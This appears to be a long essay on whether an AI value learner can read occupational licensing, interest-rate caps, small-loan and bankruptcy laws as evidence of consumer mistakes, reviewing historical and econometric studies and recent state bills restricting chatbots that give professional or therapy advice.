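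Certification is enough if customers' only problem is that they can't tell good practitioners from bad ones. They can look for a locksmith with the title or hire a cheaper one without it. A legislature that chooses licensing instead must have some further reason. It may think that customers would choose badly even if they had the facts, or that bad work harms other people, as when a leaking drain spreads disease to the neighbours. Or it may want to benefit the practitioners.

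Certification also gives a learner evidence that licensing takes away. If many people knowingly hire uncertified locksmiths and go back to them, the learner has some reason to think the choice suits them. Under licensing nobody can lawfully make that choice, so the learner can't observe how it turns out.

### Who asks for a licence

A 1952 report by the Council of State Governments describes a group that visited a Midwestern governor to seek a licensing law for their trade, which they said would keep out frauds and incompetents. When the governor asked whether they were concerned about the public's safety or wanted a monopoly that would raise prices, their spokesman smiled and said, "we're interested in a little of each."

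Economists who hold the private-interest view emphasize that the people who ask legislatures for licensing are rarely customers. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter that drew on Illinois records from the 1950s, observed that complaints about unlicensed practitioners did not come from consumers. It concluded that boards administered the licensing laws to raise practitioners' incomes.

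But consumers might well have stayed silent even if they were being hurt. A patient may never learn that her doctor was incompetent, and if she does, she has little to gain from campaigning for a law that will mostly protect other people. Competent practitioners also suffer when quacks give their trade a bad name, just as producers of pure honey suffer from the sale of coloured syrup. Both theories therefore predict that most requests for licensing will come from practitioners.

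A board's use of its powers can be more revealing. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by about 2003 people who weren't dentists were offering the service for less. Most of the dentists who complained to the board objected to the newcomers' low prices, and few mentioned any danger to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, many of them with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. The newcomers left the market, even though state law didn't specify whether whitening counted as dentistry.

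The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with suppressing competition and rejected its argument about safety, citing evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board claimed immunity from antitrust law as an arm of the state. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. The majority held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The dissenters answered that states had put practitioners on such boards since the nineteenth century and had meant to leave the decisions to them.

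The case is good evidence of how one board interpreted its scope of practice, but it offers little evidence of why legislatures first licensed dentists. At least 37 states had done so by 1900, long before anyone sold teeth whitening in shopping malls. A learner should therefore separate the rule that only a dentist may pull a tooth from the board's later claim that only a dentist may whiten one, which came from people who were losing customers.

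### The dates of the first licensing laws

By 1900 every state was licensing physicians, but almost none licensed beauticians before the 1920s. Researchers have used such differences between states and between occupations to infer who wanted the laws.

In an early study published in 1971, Stigler tested whether states licensed an occupation sooner if its members made up more of the labour force, which would give them more votes, and if more of them worked in large cities, where they could organize more easily. He did this for eleven occupations. The table shows the estimated effect of working in large cities for seven of them, with an asterisk marking effects that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The last column gives the share of the differences in licensing dates between states that the two factors together explain.

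| Occupation | Licensing date if 10 percentage points more of its members work in large cities | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinarians | 3.7 years earlier* | 33% |
| Barbers | 2.6 years earlier* | 15% |
| Physicians | 2.4 years earlier* | 17% |
| Embalmers | 0.4 years earlier | 1% |
| Nurses | 0.3 years earlier | 18% |
| Beauticians | 0.6 years later | 13% |
| Chiropractors | 1.2 years later | 8% |

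Stigler counted nine of the 22 estimates for an occupation's size and its concentration in cities as significant, all in the direction he expected. He admitted that the results were "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities still mattered, but size did not. He partly blamed crude data. For example, he used 1930 measurements for barbers, although fourteen states were licensing them by 1910.

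The theory fit veterinarians better. They were the only occupation in the group with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, who would have had to pay more for a licensed veterinarian and were numerous and organized enough to object. As the theory predicts, states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. But farmers who dealt with animals every day may also have been better judges of a veterinarian's work, which could also explain the delay.

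Stigler thought cities affected licensing because practitioners there could organize more easily. Law and Kim pointed out that cities also make quality harder to judge, because people buy from strangers, whereas in a small town they know whose patients recover. By 1900, those strangers were increasingly specialists whose training few customers understood.

To separate the two explanations, Law and Kim studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930, eight of which Stigler had also covered. They used a form of event history analysis suited to data from a census taken every ten years:

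log[P / (1 − P)] = λ + θU + πL + ρL²

Here P is the chance that a state without a law adopts one, U is the share of its people who live in towns and cities, and L is the number of practitioners per thousand people. The squared term allows for the possibility that very large groups have trouble organizing. When occupations are pooled, each has its own constant λ.

When Law and Kim analyzed all eleven occupations together, both urbanization and the number of practitioners mattered. They estimate that the odds of adopting a law were about 58 percent higher in a state that was 50 percent urban than in one that was 20 percent urban. Going from one practitioner per thousand people to two nearly tripled the odds. When they took each occupation separately, the number of practitioners was significant for eight, but the urban share for only four: architects, lawyers, physicians and veterinarians. So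 the evidence that practitioners' numbers mattered is, if anything, broader than the evidence that anonymous markets did. Law and Kim reply that practitioners would have wanted the laws under either theory.

Law and Kim put more weight on which occupations came first. Allowing for numbers and urban share, states licensed dentists, veterinarians and physicians sooner than barbers. A bad dentist can do lasting damage that a patient couldn't have foreseen, while a customer can easily see a bad haircut, and it grows out. Architects and nurses fit this account less well, because states also licensed them sooner than barbers, even though Law and Kim describe them as working mostly for firms, which can judge them better than a household can.

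Law and Kim also found that the first licensing laws slowed the growth of only four of the eleven occupations: architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. If practitioners obtained the other laws to keep people out, they gained little from them. For physicians, the rules that most reduced entry were those requiring a four-year medical degree and two years of college before it. States with stricter rules had fewer deaths among infants and mothers and from appendicitis, but their physicians did not earn more. Physicians there also faced more malpractice suits, which they are unlikely to have wanted. Law and Kim suggest that the new standards made it easier to prove that a doctor had fallen short.

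These results are more informative than Stigler's dates because the two theories predict different effects on quality. They are still indirect evidence of what legislators intended. A state whose voters cared about health might have adopted strict licensing and clean water at about the same time. The finding on appendicitis is the most persuasive, since appendicitis strikes more or less at random and its outcome depended on the surgeon.

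Carollo and colleagues extended the inquiry to more than 200 occupations between 1870 and 2020. In their preliminary 2022 results, states were more likely to regulate occupations whose tasks could plausibly endanger the public. They also measured organization directly by recording when each occupation founded a state professional association. The probability of regulation rose by about 15 percentage points in the five years after an association was founded.

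An association might have formed because a bill was already on the way, so this number may overstate what organizing achieved. Still, it bears more directly on private-interest theory than a count of barbers in cities does. In the 2025 version of the paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that public and private interests both helped licensing to spread. In their model, this can happen even if politicians care only about support. Licensing a dangerous trade pleases its established members and meets less resistance from customers, some of whom welcome the protection.

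### What the judges made of the laws

In the decades around 1900, licensing laws also had to satisfy suspicious judges. American courts disapproved of class legislation, meaning laws that favoured one group at others' expense without serving the public. A state could restrict who worked in a trade to protect health, safety or morals, but not simply to spare the trade's members from competition. Anyone a licensing law kept out of work could ask a court to decide which of these purposes it served.

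Kanazawa (2023), in *The Efficiency of Occupational Licensing during the Gilded and Progressive Eras*, used state court decisions as a test. He collected 569 cases from 1885 to 1911, covering seventeen occupations. He classed nine, including physicians, dentists and pharmacists, as professional, because customers would have found the quality of their work hard to judge. He classed the other eight, including barbers, plumbers and peddlers, as non-professional.

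In 188 of the cases, someone argued that the law was unconstitutional. Eight of the 103 challenges to laws for professional occupations succeeded, or 8 percent. For non-professional occupations, Kanazawa reports 49 successes in 85 challenges, which would be 58 percent, but he gives the rate as 46 percent. Either way, challenges to the non-professional laws succeeded far more often.

The remaining cases were about technicalities, such as whether a licence from one county was valid in the next. They provide a useful comparison, because a judge's view of monopoly should matter less there. Kanazawa estimated the chance that an otherwise average challenge would succeed:

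| | Constitutional challenge | Technical challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Professional occupation | 2.6% | 16.1% |
| Non-professional occupation | 21.4% | 25.3% |

Challengers to non-professional licensing laws were about one and a half times as likely to win on technicalities as challengers to professional ones, and eight times as likely to win on constitutional grounds. We would expect this difference if judges were asking whether the public needed the law.

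Judges reviewing licensing laws often asked whether customers could judge the work themselves. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld the licensing of physicians in *Dent v. West Virginia*, reasoning that nearly everyone may need a doctor but few people can judge one. Horseshoers organized in the 1890s, when small shops were undercutting their prices, and obtained licensing laws in several states, but courts in Illinois, New York and Washington struck them down. Shoeing a horse took modest skill, and the owner could see whether the job was done right.

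Judges disagreed about whether licensing plumbers protected public health. The argument for licensing was that bad plumbing could spread disease and householders couldn't inspect the pipes behind a wall. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted this argument in 1898, but Washington's rejected it in 1906, asking "why should a court blindly declare that the public health is involved" when everyone else knew that the aim was to control the business.

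If the judges were right, a learner reading the statutes of 1911 could have trusted those that survived court review more than the rest, because the judges didn't owe their seats to the horseshoers. But judges had their own prejudices. They belonged to a licensed profession, and may have believed more readily that physicians needed protection from quacks than that plumbers did. Kanazawa's two groups differ in social standing as well as in how hard their work is to judge, and he acknowledges that he can't rule out an effect of status.

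The cases are also not fully independent of one another. Half of the constitutional challenges to professional laws involved physicians, and after 1889 a state judge could follow *Dent*. Kanazawa found the same pattern when he left out individual occupations, so physicians alone don't account for it, but courts could have applied *Dent*'s reasoning to dentists too.

Constitutional challenges to licensing laws are now rare, and Kanazawa suggests this may be because judges became more willing to defer to legislatures. A learner that trusted old professional licences partly because courts had examined them would not have that reason to trust a licence from 1970.

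### Reserving advice for licensed humans

Legislators now have to decide whether software may do the work of licensed people. In April 2025 the New York senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill 7263, which would have made companies liable for what their chatbots told people. According to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, the original bill barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that a human would need a professional licence to give. Users could sue for their actual losses.

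In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) defended the bill by comparing chatbots with impostors. She argued that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill is criminally liable, so the same standard should apply to a chatbot that claims a medical licence. This is a good argument against false claims, but the bill's original wording imposed liability even if the chatbot had never claimed to have a licence, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects.

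Suppose a chatbot that has plainly identified itself as software tells a tenant whether her landlord has given her enough notice to leave. Under the original bill, its answer could still be unlawful, because a person who answers such questions without a law licence may be practising law. If the answer was right, she would have no losses to sue over. But the company couldn't know in advance which answers would be wrong, so it might block them all. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might then get no advice.

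The Senate later narrowed the bill. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids operators from knowingly letting a chatbot "impersonate" a practitioner in a way that would be unlawful for a human. Instead of allowing private lawsuits, it lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't excuse an impersonation, but an operator isn't liable if a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards. The chatbot could probably answer the tenant's question as long as it didn't pose as a lawyer, though the bill doesn't define impersonation.

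If the original bill had passed, a learner might have concluded that people make a mistake when they take legal advice from software. The amended bill would support only the weaker conclusion that people are worse off when software gives them false information about its credentials. Someone who believes a false credential is misinformed, like the woman who crossed town for the "half-price" coat.

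The evidence behind the bill was narrower than either version. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that the sponsor's memo relied on a *New York Times* report about warnings from the American Psychological Association. The association had told federal regulators about two teenagers who confided in chatbots that claimed to be therapists. One killed himself, and the other became violent towards his parents. We can't tell from these cases whether the false credentials caused the harm or whether an openly artificial companion would have been just as dangerous. The association also represents psychologists, who know more than most people about the risks of bad therapy and who stand to lose clients to cheap software.

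The amended bill nevertheless covers fourteen areas of licensing law. Besides psychologists, social workers and mental health counsellors, they include physicians, nurses, pharmacists, lawyers, veterinarians, architects, engineers and land surveyors. Accountants are missing, although a chatbot posing as an accountant could cost someone a lot in tax. The cases of the two troubled teenagers don't explain why the list includes surveyors but not accountants. A general ban on false credentials would have been easier to defend as a response to deception.

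The bill reached its third reading, the stage before a full Senate vote, on March 4, 2026, according to the law firm Dechert. By July it had not become law, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) listed it in the Rules Committee.

Dechert contrasts it with laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, which apply only to mental health, but these three laws restrict different things. Tennessee's forbids companies to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, much as certification protects a title. Nevada's also forbids them to offer a system built to provide care that would require a licence if a human provided it. Illinois's, from August 2025, bans AI therapy even when everyone knows it is AI.

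The Illinois law is the hardest of these to classify. The state's licensing department said it would protect both patients from unqualified AI products and the jobs of behavioural health workers. But the law also restricts licensed therapists, who may use AI for paperwork but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Therapists who wanted only to keep out competitors would have had no reason to give up a tool that could let them see more clients, so this restriction is better evidence of real concern about the software.

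How well founded the worry is depends on the software. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either a chatbot designed for therapy or a waiting list. After four weeks, the chatbot group had improved more. Staff were watching the conversations and could step in, which a company selling companionship to teenagers may not do. The trial also didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, though many people would otherwise be waiting. The Illinois ban makes no exception for a product that has passed such a trial.

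## Whether licensing protects consumers

A licensing law may protect customers even if practitioners sought it to raise their own incomes, and a well-meant law may not help customers at all. A value learner therefore has to consider a law's effects as well as who wanted it. Economists can study the effects of licensing by comparing American states, which differ in the occupations they license. *The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020) reports that only two states require a licence for logging, while 43 require one for commercial fishing.

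### What customers get for the higher price

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used a government survey that asked more than 600,000 workers between 2015 and 2018 whether they held a licence. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't. Comparing their wages directly would be misleading if Minnesota paid everyone more. Suppose dental assistants earn 20 percent more in Minnesota, while workers in occupations that the two states treat alike earn 5 percent more there. The remaining 15 percent is the estimated effect of the licence. Kleiner and Soltas made such comparisons across all the states and about 450 occupations at once, with an equation of this form:

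y = α<sub>o</sub> + α<sub>s</sub> + βL + e

Here y is an outcome such as the logarithm of a worker's wage, α<sub>o</sub> is what is typical of the occupation nationwide, and α<sub>s</sub> is what is typical of the state. L is the share of workers in that occupation and state who hold a licence, and e covers everything else. β is the effect on y of going from no workers licensed to all workers licensed.

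In one study, licensing an occupation raised hourly wages by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent, and reduced the number of workers by 29 percent. It also delayed young workers' entry by about 1.1 years, longer than the extra schooling alone would explain.

Kleiner and Soltas judged whether people were better off by revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they value. If fewer people enter an occupation even though it pays more, the extra pay must be too small to make up for the training. If customers spend less on an occupation's services after the price rises, the improvement in quality must be too small to make up for the higher price. On this reasoning, licensing destroys about 12 percent of the surplus, or total benefit, that workers and customers get from trading an occupation's services. Workers bear 70 percent of the loss and consumers 30 percent.

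Established workers can have a reason to campaign for licensing laws that cost workers so much, because a grandfather clause often gives them the higher wage without the training and leaves later entrants to bear the loss.

If a service costs $100 without licensing, and licensing raises its price in line with wages, it will cost $115. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers' willingness to pay rises by 80 percent of that $15 increase, or $12, so customers lose $3.

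Nobody asked customers for the $12 figure. It comes from what they spent and from an assumption about how easily they switch to other services. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. In the model, the price rises, after allowing for better quality, by

(percentage fall in spending) / (ε − 1)

The figures behind the welfare estimate imply that spending on a newly licensed occupation falls by about 6 percent. Kleiner and Soltas mainly assume an elasticity of 3, which gives an increase of 3 percent, but they also report results for other values.

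| Assumed elasticity | Share of price rise offset | Extra value of a $100 service | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23% | $3.50 | $11.50 |
| 2 | 62% | $9 | $6 |
| 3 | 81% | $12 | $3 |
| 6 | 92% | $14 | $1 |

Even with an elasticity of 3, the loss to consumers isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within each state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In their model, a fall that small would mean that spending rose and consumers gained. Workers lost in every version they tried, so the evidence that licensing hurts workers is much stronger than the evidence that it hurts consumers.

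Kleiner and Soltas also say they don't entirely understand why states license the same occupation differently, and the states' reasons could distort the comparison. For example, if opticians tended to win licensing laws in states where they were already scarce and well paid, some of the scarcity and high pay attributed to the licence would have existed before the law.

These results don't cover medicine or law. Every state licenses physicians, so nobody can observe what patients would pay for a doctor who didn't need a licence. Kleiner and Soltas left out 32 occupations for this reason. Among the rest, licensing increased willingness to pay by a larger amount in occupations that more states license. If the same pattern continued, licensing would raise willingness to pay by about 50 percent in occupations that every state licenses, enough to justify its cost, and by nothing in those that no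 state licenses. This extrapolation goes beyond the data, but it gives a learner some reason to trust a licensing law more when most states have one, at least if the states didn't simply copy one another.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

Researchers can judge a service by its customers' death rates instead of their opinions. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) does this for midwives. In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so maternal deaths are unusually good evidence of the quality of the attendant's work. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states that had let anyone practise midwifery began to require a licence.

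After a state passed a midwife licensing law, its maternal death rate fell by 7 to 8 percent relative to other states. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If that share didn't change, the laws prevented about 18 percent of deaths among mothers attended by midwives, or roughly one death for every 850 births they attended.

If a general improvement in hygiene had caused the fall in maternal deaths, deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they didn't. Maternal deaths also hadn't started to fall faster in these states before the laws took effect. Attendants sometimes hid a death in childbirth by recording another cause, such as kidney inflammation, but recorded deaths from the causes they were most likely to substitute didn't rise.

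The requirements for midwives were often slight. Mississippi had no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Even in states that required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, maternal deaths fell by about 5 percent. They seem to have fallen further where midwives had to graduate from a midwifery school, but that difference could be due to chance.

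Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, had campaigned for these laws alongside public health officials. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, an infection that caused about half of maternal deaths, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often with doctors than with trained midwives. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist. A learner that distrusted every law competitors had campaigned for would have rejected these, which saved lives. But the learner would also have been wrong to adopt the campaigners' view that women should prefer doctors. The evidence supports only the claim that trained midwives were safer than untrained ones.

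Licensing can also give customers a choice they didn't have before. Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who weren't nurses. A value learner that read every licensing law as a warning would misunderstand the midwife laws, because they made home birth easier to arrange.

### When states make the rules stricter

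The midwifery laws brought basic training to an unregulated trade. Most current disputes concern how much more to demand of people who already need a licence, and the evidence for stricter rules is weaker. Anderson and colleagues review several studies of such rules. Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work seemed to cost more in those states. Requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision didn't measurably improve babies' health, but it made caesarean sections more likely.

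Tests for schoolteachers show how a stricter licensing rule can fail to improve quality. In a 2008 article, Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan compared states that required new teachers to pass a standardized test with states that didn't. They found that testing raised teachers' pay but didn't bring in teachers with stronger educational backgrounds. A test keeps out people who lack the skills it measures, but preparing for it takes time and money, which may deter good candidates who could easily find other work. But educational background is an imperfect measure of teaching quality, and Bradley Larsen later found that stricter requirements were associated with some gains in quality, mainly in high-income areas.

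Larsen also worked on a study of home repairs, where customers choose for themselves. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses records of more than a million requests from an online platform where people describe a job and professionals bid for it. Customers see each bidder's price, reviews and average rating, along with a badge if the platform has verified the bidder's licence.

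Checking a licence typically took about six days, and the platform's employees said the delay had nothing to do with the professional. The researchers could therefore compare each professional's chances of being hired just before and just after the licence badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, whereas a first review immediately raised the chance of being hired. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home services, fewer than 1 percent named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61 percent were sure the person they hired had a licence, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract.

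Customers may have ignored the badge because they assumed everyone had a licence, so the researchers also compared places with stricter and looser rules. Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again. The published version, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes, which would make a licence less useful where reviews are plentiful. But customers can't judge wiring hidden behind a wall, and the researchers acknowledge that ratings may miss hidden dangers, harm to other people, and rare but serious mistakes.

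### Why willingness to pay cannot test a mistake label

The customers in Kleiner and Soltas's model can't tell which electricians have trained, but they know the average level of training and what training is worth. They are like the honey buyers who couldn't tell pure honey from syrup. Willingness to pay is a fair test of licensing for that problem, because customers will pay more if a licence guarantees quality they want.

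A value learner that treats a licensing law as evidence of a mistake is assuming that customers misjudge what workers' training is worth. Kleiner and Soltas assume that customers judge it correctly, and say that any analysis based on revealed preference must do the same. They acknowledge that licensing could help customers who "mistakenly undervalue worker training", such as people who hire a handyman for work that needs an electrician.

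Suppose a licensing law raises the price of a small wiring job from $100 to $115, and customers are willing to pay $12 more for the training it requires. If they judge the training correctly, the law leaves them $3 worse off. But if the training prevents one fire in every 5,000 jobs, and a fire costs the customer $200,000, it is worth $40 a job. Customers who value it at only $12, because they think it prevents one fire in about 17,000 jobs, are then $25 better off under the law. If the training prevents no fires and customers value it only because the certificate impresses them, they lose the full $15. An economist would see the same prices and spending in all three cases.

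In general, if customers notice a fraction k of the true benefit, the licence is worth its price to them when

(rise in willingness to pay) / k > rise in price

With Kleiner and Soltas's central estimate of 80 percent, customers gain from licensing whenever k is below 0.8. They would have to overlook much more of the benefit for their gain to outweigh workers' losses. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that benefits to third parties, such as neighbours spared a fire, could reverse their overall result only if they were about as large as the benefits customers already pay for. Benefits that customers overlook would count the same way. Kleiner and Soltas consider third-party benefits that large implausible in the occupations they studied, but they say there is little evidence either way.

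A learner that used willingness to pay to test licensing laws would be reasoning in a circle. It consulted the laws because people's behaviour could not show which of their choices were mistakes. If it then rejects a law because customers won't pay more for licensed work, it is relying on their behaviour again and assuming they made no mistakes. The test also becomes more misleading as customers' mistakes get worse. People who see no danger in bad wiring will pay nothing extra for a trained electrician, so the learner would conclude that the licence is a waste.

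A learner could just as easily trust the law too much. If it treated customers' indifference to licences as further proof that they choose badly, nothing they bought could ever count as evidence against the law. The platform study doesn't show whether customers are choosing badly, since they may ignore the badge because reviews give them enough information or because they trust reviews too much.

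### What deaths and regrets can add

Deaths in childbirth provide evidence that avoids this circularity, because they don't depend on what mothers thought of their midwives. The learner still needs a normative assumption, but the assumption that these women wanted to live is about as safe as any. Smaller risks are harder to interpret, because people may accept them in return for a lower price or a practitioner who speaks their language. Many licensed occupations, such as interior design, may have no comparable outcome to count.

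Even a clear improvement in health doesn't show that customers had been making a mistake. Under the midwifery laws, midwives learned to keep clean and to recognize when a birth was going wrong. A woman in rural Mississippi may have chosen the best attendant she could find and afford both before and after the law. In that case, the law would have saved lives by improving her options rather than by correcting a mistake. To conclude that she had made a mistake, the learner would also need evidence that a safer attendant was available on terms she would have accepted if she had understood the risk.

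Regret seems to provide only some of that evidence. A customer looking back knows more than she did when she chose, but she can regret only what she discovers. A homeowner whose faulty wiring has not yet caused a fire may still be recommending the electrician to friends. Some of the people harmed most, including the mothers who died, can't report regret at all.

People also confuse bad luck with bad judgment. Suppose 5,000 customers each save $15 by hiring an unlicensed electrician, and one of them has a $200,000 fire that a trained electrician would have prevented. That customer will regret the choice and the others probably won't, although all of them took the same risk. Each accepted an expected loss of $40 to save $15, so if they cared only about money, all of them chose badly. A learner that counted regrets would find only one mistake. If the fire had cost $50,000, the expected loss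 would have been $10 and all of them would have chosen well, but the learner would still find one mistake.

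## How lenders, merchants and reformers shaped credit rules

Unlike licensing laws, credit laws mostly restrict what established sellers may charge, so lenders often have reason to fight them. If a value learner treats credit statutes as labels for consumers' mistakes, some labels will exist because an interest group wanted the rule, and others will be missing because an interest group blocked it.

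### Interest caps and the people who could vote

A usury law sets a maximum interest rate. A learner could infer from a 6 percent cap that anyone who borrows at 10 percent is making a mistake, and supporters have long defended such caps as protection for desperate borrowers. But a cap can also protect established businesses from new ones. Suppose a mill owner who can pledge land borrows at 5 percent, while a newcomer with nothing to pledge would have to pay 10. A 6 percent cap doesn't affect the owner, but no lender can lawfully charge the newcomer enough to cover the risk. The owner keeps his customers and faces less competition for loans.

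Benmelech and Moskowitz (2010), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, compared interest-rate caps in 33 American states between 1787 and 1891. To measure the political power of the established rich, they used laws that allowed only landowners or taxpayers to vote. When a state had such a law, its cap was 1.32 percentage points lower, after allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states. If the caps had existed to protect poor borrowers, one would expect them to be lowest where the poor could vote.

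The timing of changes to rate caps also fits the private-interest explanation. Legislatures raised their caps during financial crises, when even the mill owner might have had to pay more than 6 percent. Afterwards, states with wealth tests for voting were more likely to lower the caps again, although poor borrowers need protection at least as much during a crisis as after it. States with wealth tests were also 22 percentage points more likely to restrict the founding of new corporations, which does not help poor borrowers.

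Interest rate caps were lower in states whose other laws suited established merchants, manufacturers and farmers. They had no clear relation to laws that suited established banks, so bankers don't seem to have been responsible for them. This fits poorly with Stigler's claim that the regulated industry usually acquires its own regulation, since the beneficiaries here were some of the industry's customers.

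Benmelech and Moskowitz concede that legislators may have harmed the weak while trying to help them. Wealthy voters may also have objected to high interest on moral grounds. In 1850, states with more church seats per person had lower interest rate caps. Whatever the motive, the caps are poor evidence of mistakes, because binding caps reduced lending and the economic effects fell mostly on the smallest borrowers.

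Merchants had more freedom than lenders. By the early twentieth century, usury laws had practically outlawed small cash loans in most states (Financial History, 2019), while the law hardly regulated instalment sales. Courts generally treated the extra charge for paying later as part of the price. A shop could therefore sell a family a $50 stove for $65 over a year, but a lender who advanced the family $50 for the stove and collected $65 broke the law. A learner that relied on these rules would infer that the family made a mistake only if it took the loan, although it got the same stove and paid the same amount either way.

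### A ceiling that lenders accepted

People who needed cash for a doctor's bill often went to loan sharks. The Russell Sage Foundation, a New York charity founded in 1907, wanted lawful lenders to take over this business. Its Uniform Small Loan Law, a model statute for states to adopt, let licensed lenders charge 3.5 percent a month, or about 42 percent a year, on loans of up to $300. Few states had previously allowed more than 10 percent a year. In return, lenders had to give borrowers a written statement of the terms and could not add fees. A borrower who repaid $100 in twelve monthly instalments would pay at most $22.75 in interest.

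Carruthers, Guinnane and Lee (2012), in *Bringing "Honest Capital" to Poor Borrowers*, traced the campaign through the foundation's archives. They call the 3.5 percent figure "a bald political compromise". In 1916 Arthur Ham, who ran the foundation's work on loans, offered that rate to the lenders' trade association to win its support for the ban on fees. The wording of Missouri's limit of six renewals only suggests such a bargain, but the archives document this one. Later research convinced the foundation that a lower rate would drive out lawful lenders, so the figure may have been roughly right, though some of the data for that research came from large lenders.

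Besides the licensed lenders, the foundation's allies included some labour unions and large employers. Loan sharks could demand repayment directly from a worker's wages, which was a nuisance for the employer too. Its opponents included the loan sharks and many citizens who thought 42 percent was scandalous. Roy Bergengren, who campaigned for credit unions (lending cooperatives owned by their members), called the charity the "42 percent foundation". *An Unlikely Alliance*, another history of the campaign, concludes that its political success depended on the foundation's alliance with the lenders' association.

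The licensed lenders could help pass one consumer law and block another that would have brought them a cheaper competitor. In 1923 a bill to allow credit unions in Illinois failed because of small-loan lenders' influence, according to Carruthers and colleagues, although their source is a letter by Bergengren.

Two-thirds of the states eventually passed the small loan law. Carruthers and colleagues found that more urban states tended to act sooner, while party control and a tradition of progressive legislation made no clear difference. In some of their models, adoption by one state made similar states less likely to follow, perhaps because opponents there saw the threat and organized. That result is fragile, since it disappeared when the researchers allowed for unmeasured differences between states.

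The law permitted loans that usury laws had banned, so a learner can infer more from it about reasonable borrowing than about mistakes. It is some evidence that a family short of cash might sensibly borrow at 40 percent, but much weaker evidence that borrowing at 45 percent is a mistake, because the exact ceiling depended on what lenders would accept.

### A consumer protection act for creditors

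In 2005 Congress passed the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act, which made it harder for people to escape their debts. The share of households filing for bankruptcy each year had risen from 0.3 percent in the early 1980s to 1.5 percent in the early 2000s, and creditors had lobbied for a stricter law. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor and later a senator, argued in *The Changing Politics of American Bankruptcy Reform* that creditors had gained influence over bankruptcy laws at the expense of bankruptcy professionals.

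Americans can file under either of two main chapters of the bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7 they give up any property the law doesn't protect, and the court cancels most of their remaining debts. Under Chapter 13 they keep their property and repay part of what they owe from future income. The 2005 Act required people with incomes above their state's median to pass a means test before they could use Chapter 7. Chapter 13 filers generally had to hand over all their disposable income for five years. The Act also made filing slower and more expensive:

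| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of filing, Chapter 7 | $868 | $1,309 |
| Average cost of filing, Chapter 13 | $2,260 | $2,861 |
| Wait before filing again, Chapter 7 | 6 years | 8 years |
| Wait before filing again, Chapter 13 | 6 months | 2 years |

Filers also had to take courses in credit counselling and financial management, which suggests that legislators blamed bankruptcy on poor judgment. A learner that took the Act's title and these courses at face value might conclude that filing for bankruptcy is usually a mistake.

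"Bankruptcy 'Reform' in Congress" (2004), by Stephen Nunez and Howard Rosenthal, found that legislators' general ideology explained most of the votes on an earlier version of the bill and that campaign contributions had a smaller effect. The House passed the final bill by 302 votes to 126, so nearly ninety supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Contributions could have mattered more at earlier stages, when leaders decided what members would vote on. Democracy Now! reported that House Republican leaders refused to consider amendments that would have limited lenders' fees and expanded disclosure. A learner relying on the Act may therefore have received a doubtful label about bankruptcy and missed a useful one about fees.

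Whether the Act protected consumers depended partly on what lenders did with the money they saved. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner predicted that lenders would lower interest rates, while Warren expected them to keep the savings. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 to each of 100 people, and the reform deters one of them from filing for bankruptcy. If that person repays in full, the bank saves $1,000, or $10 per loan, and could cut its interest rate by one percentage point without losing money.

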